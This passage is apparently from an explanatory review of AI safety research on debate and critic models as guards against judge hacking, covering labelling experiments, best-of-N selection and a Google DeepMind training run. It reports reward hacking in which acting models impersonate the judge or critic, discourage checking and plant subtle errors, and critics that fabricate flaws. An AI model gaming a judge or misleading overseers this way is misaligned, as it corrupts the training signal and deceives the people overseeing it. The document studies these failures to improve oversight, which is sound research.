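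The benefit of a critique tracked the critic's lead over the judge working alone. By the published error counts, the critic's macro-F1 was higher than the judge's by about 19 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 18 for Gemini and 12 for Opus, and one critique raised the judge's score by 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0 points respectively. The critic's lead was under one point for the smaller Qwen pairing, and with gpt-oss the critic did worse than the judge. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critique was within 3 points of the critic's own.

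Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a further test on the larger Qwen pairing supports this part of the explanation. The researchers kept the same answers and critiques and changed only the judge, its prompt, or both. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the acting model's defence, trace an example itself and name a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. The simpler replacement prompt omitted these instructions.

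| Judge and prompt | Judge alone | With one critique | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.846 | 18.5 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.847 | 10.1 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.847 | 4.6 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.846 | 5.7 |

A better judge or a better prompt raises the score without a critique but hardly changes the score with one, so the gain from the critique shrinks. A developer who can use a judge as strong as the critic would get most of the benefit without a critique, although adding one still produced a significant gain in that case.

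With the simpler prompt, full debate's advantage over consultancy for the 35B judge fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so about half of the original gain came from a prompt that hurt the baseline. The original prompt's demand for a failing input sometimes led the judge to invent one. In one full debate, the acting model and the critic both said that a correct program was correct, but the judge rejected it for a bug that an explicit check in the code prevents.

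No prompt was best for every judge. The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four conditions, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format. It still gained nothing from debate. The researchers did not repeat the puzzle pairings with the simpler prompt, so the 14.0 and 15.7 points there may be partly due to the prompt's wording.

### Does the judge check the critique?

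A critic with a real lead is no use if the judge ignores or misreads what it writes. Elasky and colleagues therefore propose that the judge must also treat a critique as a claim to check instead of testimony to summarise. They had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and mark whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule. These are the rates among verdicts that turned out to be correct:

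| Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The three judges that became more accurate with a critic kept checking, while the other two mostly stopped. In one gpt-oss example, the acting model's program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic pointed out that input but misstated the program's output. The judge then wrote a table in which the program printed 1 because of a nonexistent special rule for 0. It passed the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

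These rates are weaker evidence than the critic's lead. One model assigned them, and no person has measured how reliable its labels are. They are also a poor guide to accuracy. When gpt-oss-20B got a critique, its checking rate fell from 67% to 16%, but its macro-F1 fell by only 1.6 points. If its verdicts were right because of checking, macro-F1 would probably have fallen much more.

The judges that appeared to be checking may instead have been following the critic. In a June update, Elasky and colleagues split the verdicts by whether the critic had been right. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall (the share of answers of a given kind that a judge labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some drop is expected, because questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. But the researchers conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping"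 much of the time, even though its prompt tells it to verify the solution itself.

If the critic is a better classifier than the judge, adopting its opinion will improve the judge's labels unless the critic has learned to mislead. Only independent checking would protect the judge against a misleading critic.

The five pairings can't separate the two explanations, because both conditions held in three of them and both failed in the other two. The results therefore don't show whether a much better critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a judge that does check would gain from a critic no better than itself. Swapping the Qwen judge varied the critic's lead over the judge, but no experiment varied only the judge's tendency to check.

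### More text and more turns

A critique gives the judge more to read and uses more computation, and either might have explained the gain. A control experiment on code tested this by having two consultants write and defend separate answers without seeing each other's work. Compared with a single consultant, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. In these preliminary runs, then, adding a second consultant did not substitute for a critic. The puzzle experiments had no such control.

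Rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. In the three successful pairings, verdicts after one critique and after a full debate agreed on 94% to 99% of tasks. With the smaller Qwen pairing, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from fail to pass and 28 from pass to fail, without making the judge more accurate overall. Rebuttals also roughly doubled the cost. With Opus, one critique and a verdict cost about $0.76 per puzzle, and a full debate cost $1.55. These results are for labelling with untrained debaters, and rebuttals may have a different effect during training.

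### Mathematics, and a more demanding baseline

At first Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out because, in pilot debates, the Qwen models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. Google DeepMind's debate training had the same problem. To rule out memorised answers, Elasky and colleagues collected olympiad problems published in the preceding months, but the models still reached right answers through nonsensical steps. They suggested grading each step against a rubric instead.

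The June update nevertheless added three sets of olympiad problems, with the verdict still on the final answer:

| Acting model and critic / judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes, which gives debate five successes in eight. That count depends on using consultancy as the baseline. In mathematics, hearing the acting model defend its answer made every judge less accurate, so debate could beat consultancy without improving on the judge alone. Compared with the judge alone, only the larger Qwen pairing improved. gpt-oss-20B did best with no critic, and Qwen3-4B did equally well with no critic and with one critique.

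In RLAIF, the usual alternative to a judge that reads critiques is one that reads only the answer. Compared with that alternative, critiques improved accuracy in four of the eight pairings, or five if the 2.3-point difference for Qwen3-4B on code is real.

All of these figures also depend on the answer key being right. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false acceptance rate from 30% for the judge alone to 90%. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. In one, the program had to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. A range from 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test failed them. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, and the researchers dropped the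 benchmark from the comparison.

### Objections from readers

One of several objections from readers of the online write-up was that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly balanced. If half the answers are right, a judge that passes 50% of answers at random scores 0.50 and one that passes 90% at random scores about 0.40, although neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. Consultancy makes judges pass more answers, so debate might look better for this reason alone.

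Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating that, for the larger Qwen pairing on code, random judges with the same pass rates as the real ones would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy. That is a difference of 1.1 points, against an observed 14. They also computed Youden's *J*, the share of right answers the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, which is 0 for any random judge. Debate beat consultancy on this measure in all five pairings they count as successes. Plain accuracy rose by less, 7.6 points for that Qwen pairing on code and 2.5 for the same models in mathematics. Differences in pass rate therefore don't explain the results, although macro-F1 makes them look larger than accuracy would.

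Another reader pointed out that critic and judge always came from the same model family, and so might miss the same errors.

The same reader who questioned macro-F1 also argued that a critic free to agree is more like an extra grader than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues agreed and said they also want to test opposed debaters. The difference matters a lot for a judge that tends to follow its critic. When a critic that is free to agree says an answer is wrong, the objection is itself evidence, because the critic would otherwise have agreed. A critic that earns 1 − *r* objects to every answer, so the judge can learn only from the content of its objections.

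## Does a critic help when answers are selected to please the judge?

The answers in the labelling experiments above did not depend on the judge's scores, but in training they change because the algorithm favours answers that score well. Best-of-N sampling imitates this without a training run. A model writes several answers to a question, and the researcher keeps the one that the judge scores highest. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it works even on commercial models whose weights are private.

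Training against a judge should help, at least at first, if the answers the judge scores highest are right more often than the model's average answer. If they are wrong more often, training will probably reinforce the mistakes.

### Selection as a stand-in for training

Suppose a model has written a pool of *N* answers and the judge's scores rank them from worst (*k* = 1) to best (*k* = *N*). Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers from the pool at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest rank. The probability that it picks rank *k* is

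$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that every draw has rank *k* or lower, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below *k*. With *n* = 1, all answers are equally likely to be selected. As *n* grows, selection increasingly favors higher-ranked answers, so a researcher can increase selection pressure without generating new answers.

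In the earlier training example, critiques raise the chance that best-of-2 picks a right answer from 50% to 75%. The judge alone ranks the four answers, from worst to best, as D (wrong), B (right), A (right) and C (wrong). Best-of-2 picks them with probabilities of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the two right answers have a combined probability of 8/16. With critiques, C falls to second-worst and the two right answers tie for first place. However we break the tie, they take the top two ranks, which have a combined probability of 12/16.

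| Draws (*n*) | Right, judge alone | Right, with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 41% | 88% |
| 10 | 6% | 99.9% |
| Very large | 0% | 100% |

With the judge alone, going from one draw to two raises the average score from 0.72 to 0.82 without changing accuracy. With more draws, the score keeps rising but accuracy falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind such methods, likewise warns that more draws make it easier to find outputs that exploit a flawed reward model's errors.

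In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared this kind of selection with reinforcement learning. They treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then used the smaller models either to select answers or to train the model that wrote them. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

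To measure how hard they were selecting, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected answers have moved from what the model usually writes. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula:

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Ten draws give a KL of 1.4, and 60,000 draws give about 10. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that the true score under best-of-*n* followed

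$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). They chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-*n* did for a similar gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the score from the reward model in use, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This similarity is the main evidence that selection can indicate how training will go. The experiments used GPT-3 models, which they considered too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they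 warned that the pattern might not hold for more capable models.

Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't spread a habit from one question to the next as training does. In the judge-only run by Kenton and colleagues, the acting model learned to add comments impersonating the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Best-of-*n* might pick an answer with such a comment, but that wouldn't make the comments more common in answers to later questions.

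Selection can only choose among answers the starting model writes. If a trick appears in one answer out of 10,000, a pool of 50 answers has a 0.5% chance of containing it. A training run samples far more answers and can reinforce the trick once it appears.

Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-*n*, but that reinforcement learning with it can produce a worse model than training with a less accurate reward model. A critic that ranks the right answers highest could therefore do well in a best-of-*n* test and still provide poor rewards for training.

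### Selecting answers and critiques together

Arcadia Alignment, a debate research group, applied selection to both sides in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, critiques and rebuttals, with its reasoning switched off to save money. The prompts forbade the critic to concede that an answer was right, and the acting model to concede in its rebuttal that the answer was wrong. This made the critic an opponent, as in debate training, whereas Elasky and colleagues had let their critic agree.

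The judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, which replied "yes" to mark an answer correct and "no" otherwise. The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This separates the answers more finely than a few votes would. With five votes per answer, many answers might tie at five out of five, and best-of-*n* could not choose among them.

The 28 questions came from three sources:

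- **LiveCodeBench:** competitive programming problems.
- **miniF2F-LEAN:** theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check each proof.
- **ARC-AGI-1:** an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles described above.

The researchers kept only questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts, so selection could either improve or worsen the result. For each question, they generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500 per question, while the judge's scores cost about $3.

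These pools allow a finite version of the contest between the best answer and the worst critique. For answers and critiques, it works as follows:

1. Rank the 50 critiques of each answer by how far they lower the judge's score.
2. Apply best-of-*m* to that ranking, so that more damaging critiques become more likely, and take the expected score. This is the answer's adjusted score.
3. Rank the 50 answers by adjusted score and apply best-of-*n*.
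4. Add up the probabilities of the answers that are actually correct. The total is the answer accuracy.

The numbers *m* and *n* control the pressure on the critic and the acting model separately, which is hard to do in a training run. Suppose an answer has two critiques, and the judge's score is 0.59 after one and 0 after the other. With *m* = 1, both critiques count equally and the adjusted score is about 0.30. With *m* = 2, the more damaging critique gets three-quarters of the weight and the adjusted score falls to about 0.15. In a pool of 50 critiques, *m* = 10 gives the five most damaging ones a combined 65% of the weight. When the debate includes rebuttals, a similar step gives more weight to those that raise the score most.

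### Code, puzzles and formal proofs

On LiveCodeBench, when the judge saw no critiques, selecting answers more strongly for high judge scores raised those scores but lowered answer accuracy. Adding critiques, without selecting among them, lowered the scores and raised accuracy. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy further. This is the study's clearest case of a critic preventing judge hacking, but it is based on only ten questions.

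On ARC-AGI-1, selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding rebuttals improved on this, so debate can help pick better answers even where the judge's errors are not yet doing harm.

On the Lean proofs, critiques again reduced judge hacking, but this time adding rebuttals raised the judge's scores and lowered answer accuracy. One possible reason is that the judge couldn't run Lean. The critic might say that a proof relies on a theorem missing from Lean's library, and the rebuttal prompt told the acting model to reply with the theorem's actual name and form. The judge would then have to choose between the two claims without being able to look up the theorem.

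A debate also uses many more tokens than an answer alone, so the researchers tested whether extra thinking would work as well. They let Sonnet think before answering, with a budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined, and selected among the new answers with the judge alone. The extra thinking made the answers more accurate in all three domains, but selection still brought accuracy back down in two of them. Debate without the extra thinking beat this control on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lost to it on the Lean proofs, where Arcadia Alignment thinks long reasoning matters more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate as a training method, because a developer pays for a critic only during training, while a model that thinks longer costs more every time someone uses it.

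Letting the judge reason before its verdict made less difference. In a test on LiveCodeBench, the researchers replaced the one-word score with the average of eight reasoned verdicts. Accuracy improved when the judge worked alone but hardly changed when it read critiques. The judge apparently got more useful information from the stronger model's critiques than from its own additional reasoning.

The broad pattern also held with two other debater models, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, with two other judges, and on 30 questions that the researchers chose at random from those Sonnet got right only some of the time. Among these questions, rebuttals helped more on the ARC puzzles than they had before. The researchers did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

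### Does it help to select the most damaging critiques?

Adding critiques changed accuracy far more than selecting among them did. Raising *m* from 1 to 10 left accuracy essentially the same in all three domains. On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, the effect was noisy or negative. With rebuttals, it looked slightly positive when *n* was high, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection among critiques did raise accuracy, because the most damaging critiques contained a numerical counterexample. In one of these problems, a random walk starts at the centre of a tree with several arms of equal length, and the program must compute the average number of steps needed to visit every node. The acting model had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample result in the problem.

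One critic tested the formula on two arms of length 1, where it gives 6. The critic miscalculated the correct value as 6 too, and concluded that the formula happened to work there. After reading this critique, the judge gave a score of 0.59. Another critic tested the same case and claimed that the correct value was 4, and the judge lowered the score to 0.

The program is wrong, but so is the critic's figure. The correct average is 5 steps, because the first step always reaches the end of one arm, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end takes three more on average. The judge reached the right verdict from a miscalculated counterexample. A similar error about a correct program could have led the judge to reject a right answer, and selecting the most damaging critique would favour that error too.

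On another problem, selecting among critiques lowered accuracy. The program was also wrong, but even the strongest critics could not find an input that exposed the error. One critique included a "concrete failing case", but its own working showed that the program gave the right result.

Switching off Sonnet's reasoning probably made this worse. The critic had to start listing flaws before it had found one, and it often withdrew several before reaching a real error. Arcadia Alignment observes that by then the judge had reason to distrust it. In Kenton and colleagues' training, the critic reasons before it writes its critique, and the judge doesn't see that reasoning or the failed attempts in it.

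The experiment also had little power to detect a small benefit. When *n* is low, even a perfect judge can't help much. If 30% of a model's answers are right, best-of-2 finds a right one at most 51% of the time, because both draws are wrong in the other 49%. When *n* and *m* are high, the estimate depends on very few samples. At *n* = 10, five of the 50 answers to each question carry 65% of the weight, so about 50 answers largely determine the LiveCodeBench result. In two of the three domains, adding rebuttals had brought accuracy close to its ceiling, leaving little room for better critiques to help. The researchers say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

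The *m* = 1 condition averages the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of an answer rather than using a single critique, so one bad critique has little effect. A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post compared averaging over a number of critiques with using the same number to find the most damaging one. Averaging accounted for most of the benefit, and selecting the most damaging critique added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, each sampled answer gets one critique, so their acting model's reward is noisier than this average would be.

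Selection among arguments did help in one earlier experiment. Elasky and Nakasako held the answers fixed, had each debater write four speeches, and kept the highest-scoring one. GPT-5-mini wrote the speeches, and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged them. On ARC-AGI puzzles, selection raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debates with one proposed answer and a critic, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In consultancy, where no critic spoke, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On programming tasks, however, selection favoured consultancy by about two points.

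That experiment measured verdicts, whereas Arcadia Alignment measured the accuracy of the selected answers. Selection can pick better answers even if the judge's verdicts don't improve, as long as the scores tend to favour right answers over wrong ones. Elasky and Nakasako call their test a loose stand-in for reinforcement learning because choosing speeches can't change the answers.

Arcadia Alignment's main explanation for the null result is that optimising the critic may matter only once the acting model has learned to exploit a fixed critic. In some experiments, accuracy with a critic began to level off or fall at the highest values of *n*, which may have been an early sign of this. Best-of-*n* can't test this explanation much further, because the acting model never updates and so can't adapt to a fixed critic as it could in training.

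## What happened when Google DeepMind trained a model with a critic?

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran full training rather than only selection, and published the results in August 2026. They trained the same starting model with and without a critic and tracked its reward, its answer accuracy and the judge's MCC. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy and MCC fell. When a critic was added, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed close to that peak.

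The comparison has one serious gap because the researchers also designed the runs with a critic to learn more slowly, but did not slow down a judge-only run to match.

### Models, problems and conditions

The acting model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and had already learned to imitate example answers. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model with frozen weights. When given the problems to solve, the judge got 65.64% of the training problems and 66.70% of the validation problems right. The acting model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a developer using an older model to score the training of a more capable successor, and it left the acting model plenty to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

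The problems came from a private collection that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers trained the model on a random half of the problems and used the other half, the validation set, only to measure progress. A program compared each final answer with a reference answer.

| Condition | What the judge reads | What sets the reward |
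|---|---|---|
| Judge only | Question and solution | Eight votes by the judge |
| Critique | Question, solution and critique | Eight votes by the judge |
| Critique and rebuttal | All of these and the acting model's reply | Eight votes by the judge |
| RLVR ceiling | No judge | The reference answer |

The first three conditions did not use the reference answers in training. The RLVR run shows roughly how well the same model could do with a perfect checker of final answers.

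The prompts mentioned a critic even in the judge-only condition, which had none. The acting model's prompt included a warning that a critic would scrutinise its solution and that the judge might be less capable than the acting model. In the judge-only condition, the judge's prompt stated that the critic was absent but would win if the answer was wrong. The judge also had instructions to ignore persuasive language and to fail any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. When there was a critique, the judge's prompt also stated that the critic had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions.

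### Reward, accuracy and the judge's verdicts

With the judge alone, accuracy peaked quickly and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell steadily. Kenton and colleagues saw the model learn to hack the judge in every judge-only setup they tried. With a critic, the reward rose less, accuracy took longer to peak, and MCC held steady for much longer.

The researchers show these changes as plotted curves and give exact figures only for the peaks:

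| Condition | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Critique | 4 | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| RLVR ceiling | 1 | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

The critic raised the peak by 2.11 percentage points. To put this in proportion, Kenton and colleagues divide it by the distance between the judge-only peak and the ceiling:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

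This is the "45% performance gap recovered" in the paper's abstract. It compares peak accuracies, so it doesn't mean that the critic prevented 45% of the hacking.

Training with the judge alone produced more than half the improvement that training with the reference answers did. The acting model began slightly below the judge's own validation score of 66.7%. Measured from that score, training with the judge alone added 5.9 points at its peak, training with a critic added 8.0, and training with the reference answers added 10.6. A model trained with a weak judge can therefore outperform that judge, at least for a while.

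Kenton and colleagues care more about how long accuracy stays near its peak than about the 2-point gain. That gain is measured at each run's best step, which a developer can't identify without reference answers. Such a developer might keep the last version of the model. By then the judge-only model has lost some accuracy, while the model trained with a critic is still close to its best. The benefit to that developer would be larger than 2 points, but the paper doesn't report the final accuracies needed to calculate it.

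According to the abstract, debate "maintains judge performance throughout training", which is a little too strong. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers compare how quickly MCC declines in different setups, including the standard judge with a critic. The critic seems to have slowed the decline a great deal without stopping it.

MCC also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, but this can't explain much of the difference. If a judge fails 10% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones, its MCC drops by only about 0.02 when the share of right answers rises from 65% to 75%.

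### Had both players stopped learning?

When the acting model and the critic train together, a flat reward curve can mean that both have stopped learning or that both are improving at the same pace, so neither wins more often. Kenton and colleagues checked which was happening by pairing the acting model from one point in training with critics from 5% of the run earlier and later. They paired the critic with earlier and later acting models in the same way.

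For about the first 40% of training, later versions of the acting model did better against the same critic. The critic improved consistently only for about the first 25%. After the 40% mark, neither model improved consistently, and the acting model's validation accuracy levelled off at about the same time.

The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which players forget how to counter old tricks. But both players stopped improving while accuracy was still 2.6 points below the ceiling, and the researchers don't know why.

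### How the acting model's answers changed

The judge-only model's tricks were to write in an authoritative tone, rely on mathematical shortcuts, declare some problems flawed, and add the comments described earlier that impersonate the judge or the critic.

The model used this last trick at length in its solution to the secretary problem, where it answered 128 instead of 704. After working out its answer, it wrote an imaginary critic's report that approved each step and found no flaws. It then added an imaginary explanation by the judge, several remarks about how easy the solution was to follow, and the words "Easy win". It also repeated phrases about being legible and robust from its prompt, which described the opponent and judge that the model imitated.

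The judge's evaluations also changed, although its weights were frozen. They shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating the acting model's steps. Since only the answers the judge read had changed, the acting model must have learned to write answers that discouraged checking.

When a critic was present, the acting model didn't develop the same hacking behaviour, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge worked step by step through the solution and the critique. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which tricks a critic prevents or how. The impersonation may have disappeared because a made-up favourable review is less useful when a real and hostile one follows it.

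One of their examples shows a critique working as intended. The problem concerns three positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. Let

$$S = \frac{x}{y} + \frac{y}{z} + \frac{z}{x}, \qquad T = \frac{y}{x} + \frac{z}{y} + \frac{x}{z}$$

The two sums, *S* and *T*, add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of *S* × *T*. The acting model used the fact that the product gets smaller as *S* moves away from 4. It showed that *S* can't be below about 3.62, treated this bound as reachable, and got a product of about 15.86.

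The critic replied that *S* can't reach the bound. The three fractions in *S* must be the roots of a certain cubic equation, and at 3.62 that equation has only one real root. The judge confirmed this by noting that the three roots would all have to be equal, which would require *S* to be 3. It then failed the answer. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so the answer was off by only about 0.1.

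The judge spent a long time looking for the true minimum and never found it, but it didn't need to because the critique had given it a smaller question it could settle. However, the researchers chose this example to illustrate an effective critique, and it comes from 65% of the way through a run with a 100-word limit. In many of its other arguments, the critic tried to sway the judge without finding a mistake.

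### A weaker judge, with and without a rebuttal

If critiques and rebuttals supply reasoning that the judge lacks, they should help most when the judge can do least by itself. To test this, Kenton and colleagues kept the same judge model but stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. This left it little chance of solving a problem before voting.

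With this weakened judge, MCC and validation accuracy both held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With no critic, the model also hacked the weakened judge faster than it hacked the standard judge.

Adding a rebuttal to the critique made up for much of the judge's weakness. The model trained with the weakened judge almost matched the validation accuracy of the model trained with the standard judge and a critique. MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the level, although a lower level slows learning.

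In preliminary runs, rebuttals had brought no advantage with the standard judge, which may help explain why earlier experiments disagree about whether rebuttals help. They brought no measurable benefit in Elasky and colleagues' study, where the judges could reason before deciding. They helped Arcadia Alignment's judge, which gave one-word verdicts, on code and puzzles but not on Lean proofs. Rebuttals may mainly help judges that can't examine the critique themselves, but this is only a possible pattern because the studies also used different tasks and models.

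The players' behaviour improved less than the verdicts did. With no critic, the acting model again impersonated the judge, writing comments such as "The judge is convinced". With one critique, the critic bluffed and the weakened judge often believed it. When the acting model could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics than it did with a critique alone. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but say they had hoped the players would learn better habits.

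They also give an example in which a rebuttal supposedly kept the judge from rejecting a correct answer. The problem was to find *x* + *y* when *y* = ¾*x* and *x<sup>y</sup>* = *y<sup>x</sup>*. The acting model solved it correctly. The critic told the judge to look carefully at one derivative but didn't say what was wrong with it, and the acting model replied that the derivative was standard. The weakened judge then accepted the answer. The paper doesn't show how the judge would have voted without the reply, and a critique this vague might not have changed its vote.

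### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, the players were prompted to work against the purpose of training. The acting model was instructed to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. The suggested method was to solve the problem correctly in private, choose one subtle error such as a changed sign, and make the rest rigorous so that the error wouldn't stand out. In some runs with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to mislead by defending wrong answers and inventing fatal flaws in right ones.

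At first the acting model obeyed, often clumsily. It drew conclusions that its own working didn't support, and in one case it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In another example, the task was to find the smallest positive whole number *n* for which *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different when rounded down. The model's method didn't produce an answer, but it still gave 1024 instead of the correct answer, 4096.

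The judge eventually rejected 1024. It first rounded the eighth root of 1024 down to 1 and claimed that 1024 was the known answer to this competition problem. It then recalculated the root and got 2, the same as the seventh root, so the values weren't all different.

As training continued, the acting model stopped following the instruction and solved the problems normally. Peak accuracy in each condition was similar to that of the same condition with ordinary prompts. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win the judge's votes than defending a deliberate mistake.

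This also happened with the judge alone, so the critic wasn't needed to override the prompt. As before, adding the critic led to a higher peak and made the judge more resistant to hacking. With the weakened judge and no critic, the model prompted to mislead also ended up hacking, but later than the model with the ordinary prompt. The researchers suggest that it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions.

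The misleading critic did not unlearn its instructions in the same way. It fabricated arithmetic errors, and the weakened judge accepted them. MCC was lower than with an ordinary critic, but the acting model's peak accuracy was about the same. An acting model can therefore keep improving while its critic routinely misleads the judge. The false accusations may have been made against right and wrong answers alike, which would lower the reward for both and preserve most of the gap between them.

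The researchers acknowledge that a prompt is a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop so easily. Kenton and colleagues worry most about a different case, in which a coding agent earns a high reward by altering the tests its code has to pass. If training rewards such behaviour often enough, the agent could become generally willing to act against its users' intentions. The researchers hope that a critic would catch the behaviour before it earned a reward, but none of these experiments measured whether a critic prevents the agent from changing in this way.

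### Hacking carries over to new problems more easily than mathematics

A model that has partly memorised its training problems can do better on them than on new ones. With RLVR, the reward on training problems was much higher than the reward on validation problems. The two rewards were much closer with an LLM judge, with or without a critic.

To see whether this depends on the amount of data, Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random 20% of the training problems. In the RLVR run, training reward rose faster than before but validation reward was lower, so the model had overfit more. The judge-only run showed smaller changes in the same direction, and its validation accuracy was also lower than with the full data.

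Part of what the model learned was how to fool the judge. Such tricks carry over to any problem, like the habits of style in Yue and Vance's experiments, whereas a method for counting typing orders helps only with similar problems. A small gap between training and validation reward, which normally suggests that a model has learned something general, can therefore come partly from these tricks.

This means that a developer would get no warning of hacking from a validation set scored by the same judge, and that a few exploitable problems in the training data could do widespread damage. The paper reports these small-data results for the judge-only and RLVR runs, so they don't show whether a critic works equally well with less data.

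### Two simpler remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce hacking without a critic. In the first attempt, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and picked the one it judged better. That solution got a reward of 1 and the other got 0. The comparison was meant to make a wrong solution look less convincing next to a right one.

The acting model hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that scored one solution at a time. The researchers say that the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness. In many pairs it had to, because both solutions were right or both were wrong. If 73% of solutions are right and the two in a pair are independent, this happens about 61% of the time. The actual rate is higher, because two attempts at an easy problem will usually both succeed. The judge must still pick a winner, so in all these cases it rewards the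 model for something other than getting the answer right.

In the second attempt, the acting model had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary judge-only run, and the model eventually hacked the judge more severely. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules diverted effort from the mathematics. They did not examine the answers from either experiment in detail.

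These failures make it less likely that any reasonable change to the judge's task would have worked as well as a critic. Early versions of debate that allowed a draw also did no better than the judge alone.

### Could slower learning explain the result?

In the runs with a critic, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a quarter of its value in the judge-only runs. They did this to keep training stable with two players. Only about half of each batch trained the model to answer problems. They give both facts as reasons why accuracy took longer to peak, and both are also reasons to expect hacking to take longer.

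About 90% of the judge-only answers contained impersonation 30% of the way through the run. As a rough estimate, if a quarter of the learning rate makes learning four times slower, impersonation would reach that level at 120% of a run of the same length, which is after the end. If the smaller share of the batch has a slowing effect too, learning could be up to eight times slower.

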